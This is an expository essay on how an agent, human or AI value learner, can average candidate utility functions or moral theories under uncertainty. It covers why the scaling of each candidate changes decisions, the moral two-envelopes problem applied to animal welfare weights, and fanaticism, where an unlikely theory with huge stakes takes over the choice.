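# Normalizing and weighting candidate utility functions under uncertainty about human values

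## What does it mean for an agent to be uncertain about what people value?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and aims. Its standard model assumes that the agent has a single, known utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and that the agent ranks its options by the expected value of that number. An agent that acts on behalf of other people often lacks such a function. A household robot or a civil servant may predict the results of each action quite well and still not know how much the people affected want those results, or whether they are worth wanting.

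The usual proposal extends the standard model to several candidate utility functions. The agent assigns each one a probability of being right, then takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Computer scientists have proposed this for machines that learn what their users want, and philosophers have proposed it for people who cannot decide between moral theories.

### What a utility function is

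If a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, that order doesn't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses this example to explain a method that Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 and that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later developed. The method is to vary the chance of Cardiff in a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok for certain. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, and we assign 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff, then Bangkok gets 3/4, the expected utility of the lottery (1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1).

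The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem of 1944 settles when such numbers exist. It puts four conditions on an agent's preferences over lotteries:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
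- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, this stays true after one mixes each of them with the same chance of some third thing.

An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The utility function is constructed from the preferences and summarizes them.

The utility function in the theorem is not unique. If u represents the preferences, so does a × u + b for any positive number a and any number b. For example, 4u + 1 gives Amsterdam 1, Bangkok 4 and Cardiff 5. If the traveller must choose between Bangkok and a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff, Bangkok has the higher expected utility under both functions, by 0.75 to 0.5 under u and by 4 to 3 under 4u + 1. The two functions rank all lotteries the same way, because probabilities sum to one and so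 the expected value of a × u + b is a times the expected value of u, plus b. The constant b, the function's zero point, cancels out when two options are compared. The factor a, its scale, multiplies every difference by the same positive number, so an agent that switches from u to 4u + 1 makes the same choices.

Other changes to the numbers do alter behaviour. Squaring the traveller's utilities gives 0, 9/16 and 1, which keeps the cities in the same order. But the traveller, who used to prefer Bangkok (0.75) to a lottery with a two-thirds chance of Cardiff (0.67), now prefers the lottery because Bangkok's utility has fallen to 0.56. So the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities reflect the traveller's preferences, while the unit and the starting point are arbitrary.

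Real people do not always meet the four conditions. In a problem that the economist Maurice Allais introduced in the early 1950s, many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair of options is the first pair with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from each, which according to Independence should make no difference. Decision theorists disagree about whether the fault lies with the people or with the axiom. Either way, a utility function for an actual person is an idealization, and an agent that tries to infer one assumes that the person's preferences are somewhat more consistent than they are.

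Most contemporary decision theorists take utility to measure preference, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes John Broome's alternative reading, on which a higher utility means that an outcome is objectively better. On Broome's reading, a moral theory can have a utility function, just as a traveller can, if the theory ranks risky options in an orderly enough way.

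### An agent with a pool of candidates

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, set out the many-candidate version for artificial agents. The target of the paper was reinforcement learning, the method in which a program learns to collect a numerical reward. Such a program has the reward as its goal, Dewey argued, and since people's goals are different, a very capable one would often work at cross-purposes to them. The proposed replacement, in a passage that LessWrong's *Value Learning* quotes, starts from "a pool of possible utility functions" and a probability for each of them, given everything the agent has seen and done. In slightly simplified notation, the agent takes the action a that maximizes

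**Σₕ P(h | past, a) × Σᵢ P(Uᵢ | h) × Uᵢ(h)**

Here h is a complete interaction history, meaning all the agent's observations and actions, including those still to come. P(h | past, a) is the probability of that history, given what has happened so far and that the agent does a now. Uᵢ is the i-th candidate utility function in the pool, and Uᵢ(h) is the number it assigns to the history. P(Uᵢ | h) is the probability the agent would give to Uᵢ being the right candidate after seeing all the evidence in h. The inner sum averages over candidates within one possible future, and the outer sum averages over futures.

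A credence that takes account of evidence is a posterior probability. The agent computes it using Bayes' rule, multiplying its earlier credence in each candidate by the probability of the evidence if that candidate were right, then rescaling the results to sum to one.

The formula uses the credences the agent would have at the end of each history, and using today's credences instead can change which action scores best. In the essay *Value learners & wireheading*, a drone must bring someone a sandwich but does not know whether to fly to her workplace or her home. Suppose its credence is 0.7 that the right utility function rewards delivery to the workplace and 0.3 that it rewards delivery to the home, with 1 for a correct delivery and 0 for a wrong one. Flying straight to the workplace then scores 0.7. Suppose the drone can also phone first, and the delay lowers the score for a correct delivery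 to 0.9. In each future where it phones, it becomes certain which utility function is right and delivers to the right place, so phoning scores 0.9. If it applied today's credences throughout, the best score it could expect after phoning would be 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, which is less than 0.7, so it would not phone.

Dewey's formula doesn't specify where the pool of candidates comes from or what an observation implies for each one. The designer has to supply both. Dewey acknowledges that value learners can learn and maximize any initially unknown utility function so long as their designers tell them what counts as evidence about it. The formula also assumes that the agent contains and maximizes an explicit utility function, or a set of them. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* adopts the same model "by fiat", noting that people often justify it by the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem.

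Assistance games use the same structure but include a human in the model. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a version in which a human and a robot act in one environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human observes. The robot starts with a probability distribution over the possible values of θ and updates that distribution as it watches the human act.

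In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts out considering every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. It can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Its average θ is 1/2, so the mixed batch is worth 50 in expectation and either pure batch 45. Then the human, who can make two items, makes two staples. If she does this exactly when θ is below 1/3, the robot's posterior is uniform between 0 and 1/3, with an average of 1/6. Ninety staples are now worth 75 in expectation, the mixed batch still 50, and ninety paperclips 15, so the robot switches from the mixed batch to staples. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that when the robot has no further chance to learn, its best policy is always to act as though the average θ were the true one.

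For years researchers solved such games only when there were around ten or fewer possible rewards. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for a building task in the video game Minecraft. The hidden parameter is the house the human has in mind, and there are more than 10^400 possible houses. On houses absent from the assistant's training, a simulated builder placed or broke about 158 blocks with the assistant's help, compared with 200 when working alone, and the pair finished about 80% of the house, compared with 71% for the builder alone. The assistant also significantly reduced the number of actions human players needed. The number of candidates is therefore no longer a decisive objection to the approach, at least when the candidates are as structured as houses.

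### Doubt about which moral theory is true

Philosophers came to the same arithmetic by asking what a person should do when unsure about ethics rather than about the facts. *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a seventeenth-century dispute among Catholic theologians over a version of this question. The Jansenists held that one should avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong, while the Jesuits allowed an action if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the one forbidding it. Philosophers returned to the question late in the twentieth century and have studied it steadily since Ted Lockhart's *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000).

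*Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) defends the rule "maximize expected choice-worthiness", which is the answer closest to Dewey's agent. Choice-worthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, according to a given moral theory. An agent following the rule multiplies an option's choice-worthiness on each theory by its credence in that theory, adds up the products, and chooses the option with the highest total. A moral theory with numerical values plays the role of a candidate utility function.

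In one of their cases, a doctor, Susan, has a single vial of medicine and two dying patients: Anne, who is human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. The whole vial would either save Anne but leave her with a disability, at a welfare of 50, or cure Charlotte completely, at 100. Giving each patient half would leave both alive at 49. Susan is certain that welfare adds up, but she thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to count for nothing or to count as much as a human's.

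| Option | Chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing (50%) | Chimpanzee welfare counts fully (50%) | Expected choice-worthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the vial | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the vial wins comfortably, even though Susan knows that one of the other two options is slightly better. She cannot tell which one, and if she had followed only one theory, she would never have split the vial. The sum is easy here because both theories count welfare in the same units, and MacAskill and Ord restrict their rule to theories whose values can be put on a common scale.

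Their main argument for the rule is that moral doubt should be treated like any other doubt. A person who has not worked out the thousandth digit of π should assign a probability of 0.1 to it being 7, and should pay up to $1 for a bet that returns $10 if it is. This holds even though the digit is a necessary truth, so they argue that moral claims being necessary truths should make no difference either. They also imagine someone deciding whether to eat chicken, who is sure that eating a person is wrong but unsure whether chickens are persons. She may not even know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about which experiences make something a person. If different rules applied to the two kinds of doubt, she might have to work hard to classify hers before deciding whether to eat the chicken.

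Some philosophers deny that moral doubt should affect what one ought to do. Brian Weatherson argues that a person who acts on her credences in moral theories cares about rightness as such, when she should care about the things that make actions right. Elizabeth Harman argues that if moral beliefs determined what one ought to do, ignorance of basic morality would be an excuse, and she thinks it is not. Brian Hedden objects that averaging across moral theories requires comparisons of value between them that nobody can make. Abelard Podgorski argues against such views that anyone who ignores her own moral credences will sometimes choose an act that she can be certain is morally worse than an available alternative. This happens when her moral and factual beliefs depend on one another. Podgorski's argument is strong because it does not rely on any intuition about conscientiousness. Hedden's objection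 bears most on the averaging agent, because it would apply to a machine as much as to a person and would no longer hold if someone found a sound way to make the comparisons.

### Where the candidates come from

An agent can have several candidate utility functions for different reasons, and the formula does not distinguish between these reasons. The example of a carbon tax shows how they differ.

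An adviser to a single voter may not know what that voter wants. The drone and Minecraft assistant examples also involve ignorance of one person's preferences. If the voter's preferences are settled enough for a utility function to describe them, only one candidate is right. The adviser's credences are then ordinary probabilities about a matter of fact, and further observation can improve them. Weatherson's and Harman's objections do not apply here, since both accept that beliefs about non-moral matters bear on what one ought to do.

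Next, suppose that the adviser works for the whole electorate and knows every voter's preferences exactly. The adviser still has as many utility functions as voters, because people disagree. None of these functions is the hidden truth about what "people" want, so the weights in the average are shares of influence rather than credences in the strict sense, and learning more about the voters will not make the weights converge on one function. The adviser also cannot tell from preferences alone whether one voter's gain is larger than another's loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left this case aside, mentioning a robot that serves a group with competing objectives only as an interesting extension.

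Doubt about ethics would remain even if the voters all agreed. MacAskill and Ord describe a government that knows all the effects of the tax, which would make people alive now poorer and people in the future better off, but does not know how to weigh one group against the other. Observing people's behaviour will not settle that question, though arguments can still change the government's credences.

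A program that advised on a real carbon tax would face all of this at once. Its designer would be tempted to combine everything under one set of weights, which is mathematically possible but can build in a judgment about how majorities and minorities should share influence. An agent makes such a judgment when it treats a 60–40 split among voters as a 60% credence in the majority's values.

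## Why does the agent's behaviour depend on the scale given to each candidate?

An agent with a single utility function can multiply it by any positive number without changing its choices. But if an agent averages several candidate utility functions, multiplying only one of them by a positive number can change which action it chooses, even though every candidate still represents the same preferences and the agent's credences stay the same.

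### Credence and scale enter as a product

Let pᵢ be the agent's credence in candidate i, and let uᵢ(x) be the expected utility of action x according to that candidate. The agent gives x the score

**V(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ × uᵢ(x)**

Now replace every uᵢ by aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, where aᵢ is a positive scale and bᵢ a zero point. The score becomes

**V′(x) = Σᵢ pᵢaᵢuᵢ(x) + Σᵢ pᵢbᵢ**

The second sum is the same for every action, so it disappears when the agent compares x with another action y:

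**V′(x) − V′(y) = Σᵢ pᵢaᵢ × [uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)]**

The zero points therefore make no difference, so long as the agent's actions cannot influence its credences. The scales can still change the ranking of actions, unless they are all equal and so form a common factor.

Credence and scale appear in the last formula only as the product pᵢaᵢ, so multiplying a candidate's scale by ten has the same effect on choice as multiplying the odds on that candidate by ten. If an agent has two candidates at even odds and multiplies the first one's utilities by ten, it will make the same choices as an agent that kept the original utilities and had a credence of 10/11, or about 91%, in the first candidate. Someone who saw only the agent's choices could not tell whether it considered that candidate likely or had given it a large scale.

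Learning does not remove the effect of the scales. If an observation is three times as probable under candidate 1 as under candidate 2, Bayes' rule triples the odds on candidate 1. The ratio of p₁a₁ to p₂a₂ also triples, but the ratio of the scales does not change, so the initial choice of scale works like a permanent bias in the prior odds. Enough evidence can outweigh this bias. If the scales favour the wrong candidate by a million to one, and each independent observation favours the right one by ten to one, six extra observations cancel the bias. But observation does little to resolve some doubts, such as how to weigh present people against future ones, and in those cases the bias remains.

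The scale matters much more in some decisions than in others. In MacAskill and Ord's example of Susan, a doctor with a vial to allocate, suppose we multiply the numbers from the theory on which a chimpanzee's welfare counts fully by k. Splitting the vial then scores better than giving it all to the human patient if k is above 1/48, and better than giving it all to the chimpanzee if k is below 24.5. Susan could be wrong about the relative scale by a factor of twenty in either direction and still do well to split the vial, because the split is almost the best option on both theories.

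In the paperclip robot example of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the values of a paperclip and a staple add up to 1 under every candidate, which is already a choice of scale. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose for simplicity that a paperclip is worth either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal probability, and a staple is worth the remainder. The mixed batch is still best on average. If instead a staple is worth 1 under both candidates, a paperclip is worth either 1/9 or 9. Ninety paperclips are then worth 410 on average, the mixed batch about 278 and ninety staples 90, so the robot makes paperclips. If a paperclip is worth 1 under both candidates, the robot makes staples. Each candidate's preferences are the same in all three calculations.

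### A human life in chickens

The effect is much larger when the candidates disagree more. Suppose an agent has two equally likely candidates, one on which a human life is worth one chicken life and another on which it is worth a million. The agent must decide how many chickens it should be willing to give up for one human.

It might set the value of a human at 1 on both candidates. A chicken is then worth 1 on the first and a millionth on the second, or about 0.5 on average, so a human is worth about two chickens. Or it might set the value of a chicken at 1. A human is then worth 1 on the first candidate and 1,000,000 on the second, with an average of about 500,000. The agent can also reach any figure in between:

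| Choice of scale | Average value of a human | Average value of a chicken | Chickens per human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human worth 1 on both candidates | 1 | about 0.5 | about 2 |
| Human worth 1 on the first and 1,000 on the second | 500.5 | 0.5005 | 1,000 |
| Chicken worth 1 on both candidates | 500,000.5 | 1 | about 500,000 |

An agent choosing between saving one human and saving a hundred chickens saves the chickens in the first row and the human in the other two. The second candidate's numbers are a million times larger in the bottom row than in the top row, while the first candidate's are unchanged. This has the same effect as raising the credence in the second candidate from 50% to 99.9999%.

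Using money to compare the candidates is itself a choice of scale. One could ask how much the agent's owner would pay to save a human if the first candidate were right, and how much if the second were, and then average the two amounts. This makes the dollar the unit by assuming that a dollar matters equally on both candidates. Nothing in either candidate's preferences supports that assumption over the assumption that a chicken, or a human, matters equally on both.

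The two conventions give different results because averaging a ratio and then inverting it is not the same as inverting it and then averaging. The results differ even when the candidates differ only mildly. Suppose a chicken counts for either two thirds or one tenth of a human, with equal credence. On average it counts for 0.38 of a human. In chicken units, a human counts for either 1.5 or 10, which averages 5.75 and makes a chicken worth 0.17 of a human. The two figures differ by a factor of about 2.2, compared with about 250,000 in the million-to-one case.

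### The two-envelopes problem

This difficulty is usually called the two envelopes problem, after Brian Tomasik's essay *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, on the website Reducing Suffering. Tomasik had once argued that people should give weight to small-brained animals because so much would be at stake if they mattered equally. In 2009 DanielLC pointed out that the argument could be reversed to favour large brains, and in 2013 Carl Shulman suggested the comparison with an old puzzle about money.

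In that puzzle, one of two envelopes holds twice as much money as the other, and you have picked one without opening it. The other envelope is equally likely to hold half as much as yours or twice as much, which averages to 1.25 times as much. So it seems you should switch, and once you have switched, the same reasoning seems to require switching back. The mistake is to use the amount in your envelope as the unit for the average, because that amount differs between the two cases. If the envelopes hold $10 and $20, yours holds $10 when switching gains $10, and $20 when switching loses $10.

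Tomasik imagines one button that would spare a human a temporary pain and another that would spare two elephants. The example uses an old estimate, kept for simplicity, that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human. The agent gives 50% credence to the view that every animal counts equally and 50% to the view that animals count in proportion to their neurons. If helping the human is worth 1 on both views, helping the elephants is worth either 2 or 1/2, an average of 1.25, so helping the elephants looks better. If helping the elephants is instead worth 1 on both views, helping the human is worth either 1/2 or 2, also an average of 1.25, so helping the human looks better.

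With money, counting in dollars avoids the problem. Tomasik argues that moral uncertainty has no equivalent of the dollar, because each moral view is a separate utility function that can be rescaled freely. If a human is worth 1 on both views, the two elephants have the higher expected value, 1.25 to 1. Multiplying the neuron-counting view by 1,000 changes none of its preferences, but it gives the human the higher expected value, 500.5 to 251.

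Rescaling can even change whether a life counts as good or bad. In another of Tomasik's examples, a man called Jim has a fairly happy life and dies at 23 after months of painful cancer. A traditional utilitarian values his happiness at +10 and his suffering at −1. A negative utilitarian, who gives more weight to suffering, thinks Jim's suffering was ten times as important as his happiness. If the two views are scaled to give his happiness the same value, the negative utilitarian's values are +10 and −100, and an equally weighted average makes Jim's life worth −40.5. If they are scaled to give his suffering the same value, the negative utilitarian's values are +0.1 and −1, and the average is +4.05.

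Tomasik concludes that one should not average moral weights over competing moral views, or should at least remember that any such average contains an arbitrary scale. The weaker conclusion follows from the algebra, but the stronger one also requires that no scale be better justified than the others, which the algebra cannot establish.

### Why doubt about facts is different

Agents routinely average over uncertain facts without running into this problem. Tomasik gives a factual version of the elephant case with only one utility function, which measures pleasure by the number of neurons firing per second in certain parts of the brain. The agent can create either one happy human or two happy elephants for one minute. Scientists have measured the human's pleasure at 1, in some unit of firing, but are unsure whether the elephants' combined pleasure is 1/2 or 2, with each equally likely.

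Here the elephants are the better bet, with an expected utility of 1.25 against 1. Choosing them gives equal chances of losing half a unit and gaining a whole one. The human is still worth either twice or half as much as the elephants, but averaging those ratios ignores the fact that half of a large quantity is more than half of a small one. A scientist who counted firings per minute would multiply all the numbers by 60 in both possible states of the world, so the elephants would still have the higher expected utility.

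An average over candidates has the same form as an average over states of the world, with "candidate i is right" in place of a state. Someone deciding whether to bet on rain has preferences about bets that pay one amount if it rains and another if it stays dry. Those preferences, together with her probabilities, determine how large a gain in the rain is compared with a gain in the dry. This requires some extra axioms, since she might value money differently in the rain. A candidate utility function, by contrast, covers only the preferences that would be correct if that candidate were right, so it includes no preference that compares a gain under it with a gain under another candidate.

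Factual doubts can still look like the two-envelopes problem when a person knows only a ratio. Derek Shiller describes a donor who learns from an oracle that a donation to a tuberculosis charity does either ten times or half as much good as the same donation to a lead-removal charity. If she already knows how much good the tuberculosis charity does, and calls it 1, the lead charity does either 0.1 or 2, an average of 1.05, so it is slightly better. If she instead knows how much good the lead charity does, and calls that 1, the tuberculosis charity averages 5.25, so it is much better. The ratio alone does not determine where she should give, but each charity does a definite amount of good, and she can look for evidence about it.

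### Can human experience serve as the unit?

Much of the debate since Tomasik's essay has been about what kind of doubt people have when they wonder how much a chicken matters. The question affects anyone who divides money between charities for people and for animals. Holden Karnofsky described the difficulty in 2018 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. On a "human-centric" view, improving a chicken's life is worth nothing compared with improving a human's, while on an "animal-inclusive" view it is worth more than 1% as much.

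If the unit is one human's weight, a credence of just over 10% in the animal-inclusive view gives a chicken more than 0.1% of a human's weight. There are so many farmed chickens that a large share of the money should then go to them. If the unit is one chicken's weight, a human is worth less than 100 on the animal-inclusive view and an astronomical number on the human-centric view, so a 10% credence in the human-centric view has almost the same effect as certainty. Karnofsky found the first method more intuitive but knew of no clear principle for preferring it.

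Shiller (2024), in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, offers such a principle for one important case. The Moral Weights Project, by the research group Rethink Priorities, estimates how much welfare animals of different farmed species can experience. It assumes hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, and treats things like brain size and behaviour as evidence of how intensely an animal feels. Every model in the project gives a human the value 1, and 0 stands for not existing as a subject of welfare. Shiller justifies fixing the human value on the grounds that people know from experience how bad a pricked finger feels, and that it feels that bad however neurons turn out to be related to pain. So anyone who learns that the ratio between human and chicken suffering is higher or lower than she thought should revise her estimate of the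 chicken's suffering.

If this is right, the doubt is factual and the human is the correct unit. St. Jules (2024), in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, reaches a similar conclusion and adds a reason against using chickens. Chickens might feel nothing and so be worth zero, and any nonzero probability of this makes the expected value of a human in chicken units infinite or undefined. St. Jules also points out that nobody thinks their own pain matters less after learning that a human brain has 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion.

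The main worry about this solution is that its result depends on who does the calculating. Suppose humans meet aliens who are as intelligent and impartial as they are, and everyone agrees on the probabilities that alien suffering is half or twice as intense as human suffering. Each group, using its own suffering as the unit, will conclude that the other matters more. St. Jules accepts this result because the two groups have different evidence, since neither knows what it is like to be the other, and because each group values its own kind of experience.

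In a more pointed version, someone has forgotten what pain and pleasure feel like. She has no unit yet, so she is indifferent between helping a human and helping an alien, and will switch to the human if paid a penny. Then she stubs her toe, takes her own pain as the unit, and will pay two pennies to switch to the alien. She can predict this loss, which suggests that something has gone wrong.

The problem may be the beliefs the story gives her. Suppose that human and alien suffering can each have an intensity of 1 or 2 on some absolute scale, and that one is twice the other. If she finds that her own has an intensity of 2, the alien's must be 1, and if hers is 1, the alien's must be 2. The alien's can be equally likely to be half or twice as intense as hers, whatever she finds, only if it can reach higher intensities than hers, and then she should have favoured the alien from the beginning.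 (She could instead spread her credence so thinly over infinitely many intensities that each has probability zero, but such beliefs cause other problems.) This answer makes her coherent, but it weakens the argument for the human unit. Introspection gives the right average only if the intensity she finds in herself is not evidence about the ratio, and it could be evidence, because two theories of how brains produce pain might well imply different intensities for humans.

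St. Jules also finds that the same problem can arise within a single human life. Suppose someone thinks an unpleasant feeling is equally likely to matter half as much or twice as much as a frustrated desire. Whichever of the two she uses as the unit, the other averages 1.25 units and so appears to matter more. St. Jules therefore recommends averaging separately for each reference point and, unless one can find the conversion rates between them, combining the results by a method that does not need a common unit.

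The disagreement seems to depend on whether there is a fact about how much a chicken suffers. Shulman and Tomasik have both suggested that physical facts may not determine which brain states count as suffering, so drawing the boundary is partly a moral decision. If so, some of the project's models are moral views as well as theories about animals, and the two-envelopes problem applies to them. Shiller finds this more plausible for insects than for chickens, whose minds are more like ours. The human unit looks well supported for someone who doubts only whether chickens feel pain as keenly as people do. It doesn't help someone who knows exactly what chickens feel but wonders whether rational beings have an additional claim on us.

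### When does the average make sense?

Computer scientists met the same difficulty in designing software to act for a user whose preferences are only partly known. Boutilier (2003), in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, examined programs that assign probabilities to the user's possible utility functions. Such a program takes an expectation twice, once over the results of an action and once over the utility functions. Boutilier observed that the program's decisions depend on how it represents each function, and used the basic axioms of decision theory to work out when those decisions are sensible.

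The condition, called extremum equivalence, requires every candidate to have the same best outcome and the same worst outcome. The program must also give the best outcome the same utility on every candidate, and likewise the worst. It can then treat its choice as a two-stage gamble, first over which utility function is right and then over outcomes, and average in the ordinary way.

An example by the blogger AlexMennen, which Tomasik quotes, shows how the choice of scale can change the decision. Applied to the traveller from the previous section, it supposes that an adviser knows she likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least. The gap between Amsterdam and Cardiff is twice the gap between Amsterdam and Bangkok on candidate 1 and ten times as large on candidate 2, and the two candidates are equally likely. The adviser must choose between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 20% chance of Cardiff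 and an 80% chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is 0 and Bangkok is 1 on both candidates, Cardiff is worth either 2 or 10, so the adviser chooses the lottery, which has an expected utility of 1.2 compared with 1 for Bangkok. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1 on both candidates, Bangkok is worth either 0.5 or 0.1, so the adviser chooses Bangkok, which has an expected utility of 0.3 compared with 0.2 for the lottery.

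Boutilier's condition selects the second calculation. On candidate 1, Bangkok is as good as a gamble with a 50% chance of Cardiff and Amsterdam otherwise. On candidate 2, it is as good as the same gamble with a 10% chance of Cardiff. The adviser can therefore replace Bangkok with a two-stage gamble that has a 30% chance of Cardiff overall. The lottery offers only a 20% chance, and a higher chance of Cardiff is better on both candidates, so Bangkok is better than the lottery.

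The argument that Bangkok is the right choice relies on the second part of the condition. Of Bangkok's 30 percentage points, 25 come from the case where candidate 1 is right and 5 from the case where candidate 2 is right. The lottery's 20 points include 10 from each case. By adding these points, the adviser assumes that getting Cardiff instead of Amsterdam is worth the same whichever candidate is right. If it were worth five times as much on candidate 2, the lottery would score 10 + 50 = 60 and Bangkok only 25 + 25 = 50. Setting Bangkok at 1 on both candidates amounts to the same assumption of equal worth. The traveller's preferences cannot show which assumption is right, because candidate 2 would describe her equally well whether she adored Cardiff or was merely indifferent to Bangkok.

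A designer can easily adopt the second part of the condition without noticing. Measuring utility by lotteries, as with the traveller's three cities, usually gives every candidate a maximum of 1 and a minimum of 0. A designer who averages candidates measured this way has already set their scales.

The first part of the condition often fails. If an adviser doesn't know whether a shopper prefers apples or bananas, and these are the only outcomes, the best outcome on one candidate is the worst on the other. The adviser could still ask her to compare outcomes across candidates, for example whether she would rather have a banana, supposing that bananas are her favourite food, or a 70% chance of an apple, supposing that apples are. With enough answers, the adviser could work out a scale for every candidate, even where the candidates disagree about what is best. But nobody can actually offer her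 these choices, because nobody can choose which candidate is right. She would also need to know in detail how much she would value each food under each supposition, and the adviser consulted her because her tastes were unclear.

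## How can one unlikely candidate take over the decision?

An implausible candidate can determine the choice between two actions despite its low credence. A candidate's influence on the choice is its credence multiplied by its stakes, the difference between the two actions' values on the scale in use. Credences cannot exceed 1, but stakes have no upper limit. If two candidates rank the actions in opposite orders, the less likely one determines the choice whenever the ratio of its stakes to the other's is larger than the odds against it. For example, a candidate with a credence of one in a million determines the choice if its stakes are a million times as large as the other's.

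People accept this mechanism in ordinary decisions. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, give the example of locking a bike. The chance of a theft on any given day is probably below 5%, but people lock their bikes because turning a key is much less trouble than losing a bike. The mechanism becomes controversial when a candidate with a tiny credence determines the decision because its stakes are enormous. Philosophers call this fanaticism.

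*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. It can see a collapsed person in the right room. The left room is closed, with a 50% chance that four people are inside. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian view, which scores the left room −1 and the right room −2. It has 1% credence in a duty-based view on which abandoning a person in plain danger is far worse, and which scores the left room −10,000 and the right room −1,000. Weighted by credence, the average scores are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right. The utilitarian view favors the left room by a weighted difference of only 0.99 × 1, or about 1, while the duty-based view favors the right room by 0.01 × 9,000, or 90.

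### From average to exponential utilitarianism

Adding more candidates can make this worse, as Stuart Armstrong shows in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* (2018). Average utilitarianism values a world by the average welfare of the people in it, and total utilitarianism by the sum. Armstrong adds "exponential utilitarianism", which multiplies the average by two to the power of the population. An agent in an otherwise empty universe can create one person, a thousand people or ten thousand people. With illustrative welfare levels, the values are:

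| Option | Average | Total | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person at 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 1,000 people at 1 | 1 | 1,000 | about 10^301 |
| 10,000 people at 0.1 | 0.1 | 1,000 | about 2 × 10^3009 |

Suppose the agent has a credence of 99% in average utilitarianism and 1% in total utilitarianism. Creating one person then scores 10, creating a thousand scores 10.99 and creating ten thousand scores about 10.1. The agent creates a thousand people, though it is 99% sure that doing so is only a tenth as good as creating one. Now suppose it moves one trillionth of its credence to exponential utilitarianism. Creating ten thousand people now scores about 2 × 10^2997, so the agent chooses that option, although it is the worst on the average view and no better than creating a thousand on the total view. The agent would avoid this choice only if its credence in exponential utilitarianism were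 below about one in 10^3009.

Unlike exponential utilitarianism, which nobody holds, strict views about lying have had serious defenders. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) describe someone who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism. She gives the remaining 0.0001% to a near-absolutist view, on which she must not lie unless the lie does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. If saving a life is worth the same on both views, as seems natural to assume, then a lie is in expectation as bad as losing 10^−6 × 10^100, or 10^94, lives. She should therefore not lie even to save everyone on Earth. Her credence in the near-absolutist view would have to fall to about 10^−90 before she could tell that lie.

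This result depends on the natural-looking assumption that the two views agree on the value of saving a life. If they agreed instead on how wrong a lie is, saving a life would count for almost nothing on the near-absolutist view, and utilitarianism would settle nearly every decision. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord make the same point about average and total utilitarianism. In a world of billions, total utilitarianism has much larger stakes if the two theories agree about worlds with one inhabitant, but average utilitarianism does if they agree about worlds with 10^100 inhabitants.

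### Why views that value large populations dominate

Greaves and Ord show that a takeover can also occur among views that philosophers defend. They compare the total view with the average view, views on which each extra person adds less value than the last, and "person-affecting" views, which count only people who already exist or will exist whatever we do.

Suppose we add one person with welfare w to n people whose average welfare is A, where w is positive but below A. On the total view this is an improvement of w, however large n is. On the average view it is a loss of (A − w)/(n + 1), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. If w is 10, A is 50 and there are eight billion people, the loss is about 5 × 10^−9. If the two views are scaled to agree about one-person worlds, a credence of just over one in two billion in the total view is enough to favour adding the person. A different scale changes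 how large the population must be for this to happen, but does not prevent it if the scale stays fixed as the population grows.

In choices about human extinction and space settlement, the stakes on the total view grow without limit as the future population grows, while the stakes on rival views remain bounded. Greaves and Ord consider an agent that is unsure only between the total view and a person-affecting view, and assume that the two views agree about the value of helping people who already exist. Suppose humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion people in each century, and the present generation can lower the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 by giving up 0.1% of its lifetime welfare. There would be 10,000 future generations, so the expected gain is a tenth of one generation's welfare, and the sacrifice is a thousandth. The net gain on the total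 view is then 99 times the loss on the person-affecting view, so the agent should make the sacrifice if its credence in the total view is more than about 1% of its credence in the person-affecting view. For settling 100,000 planets, the ratio of gain to loss is about 100 million.

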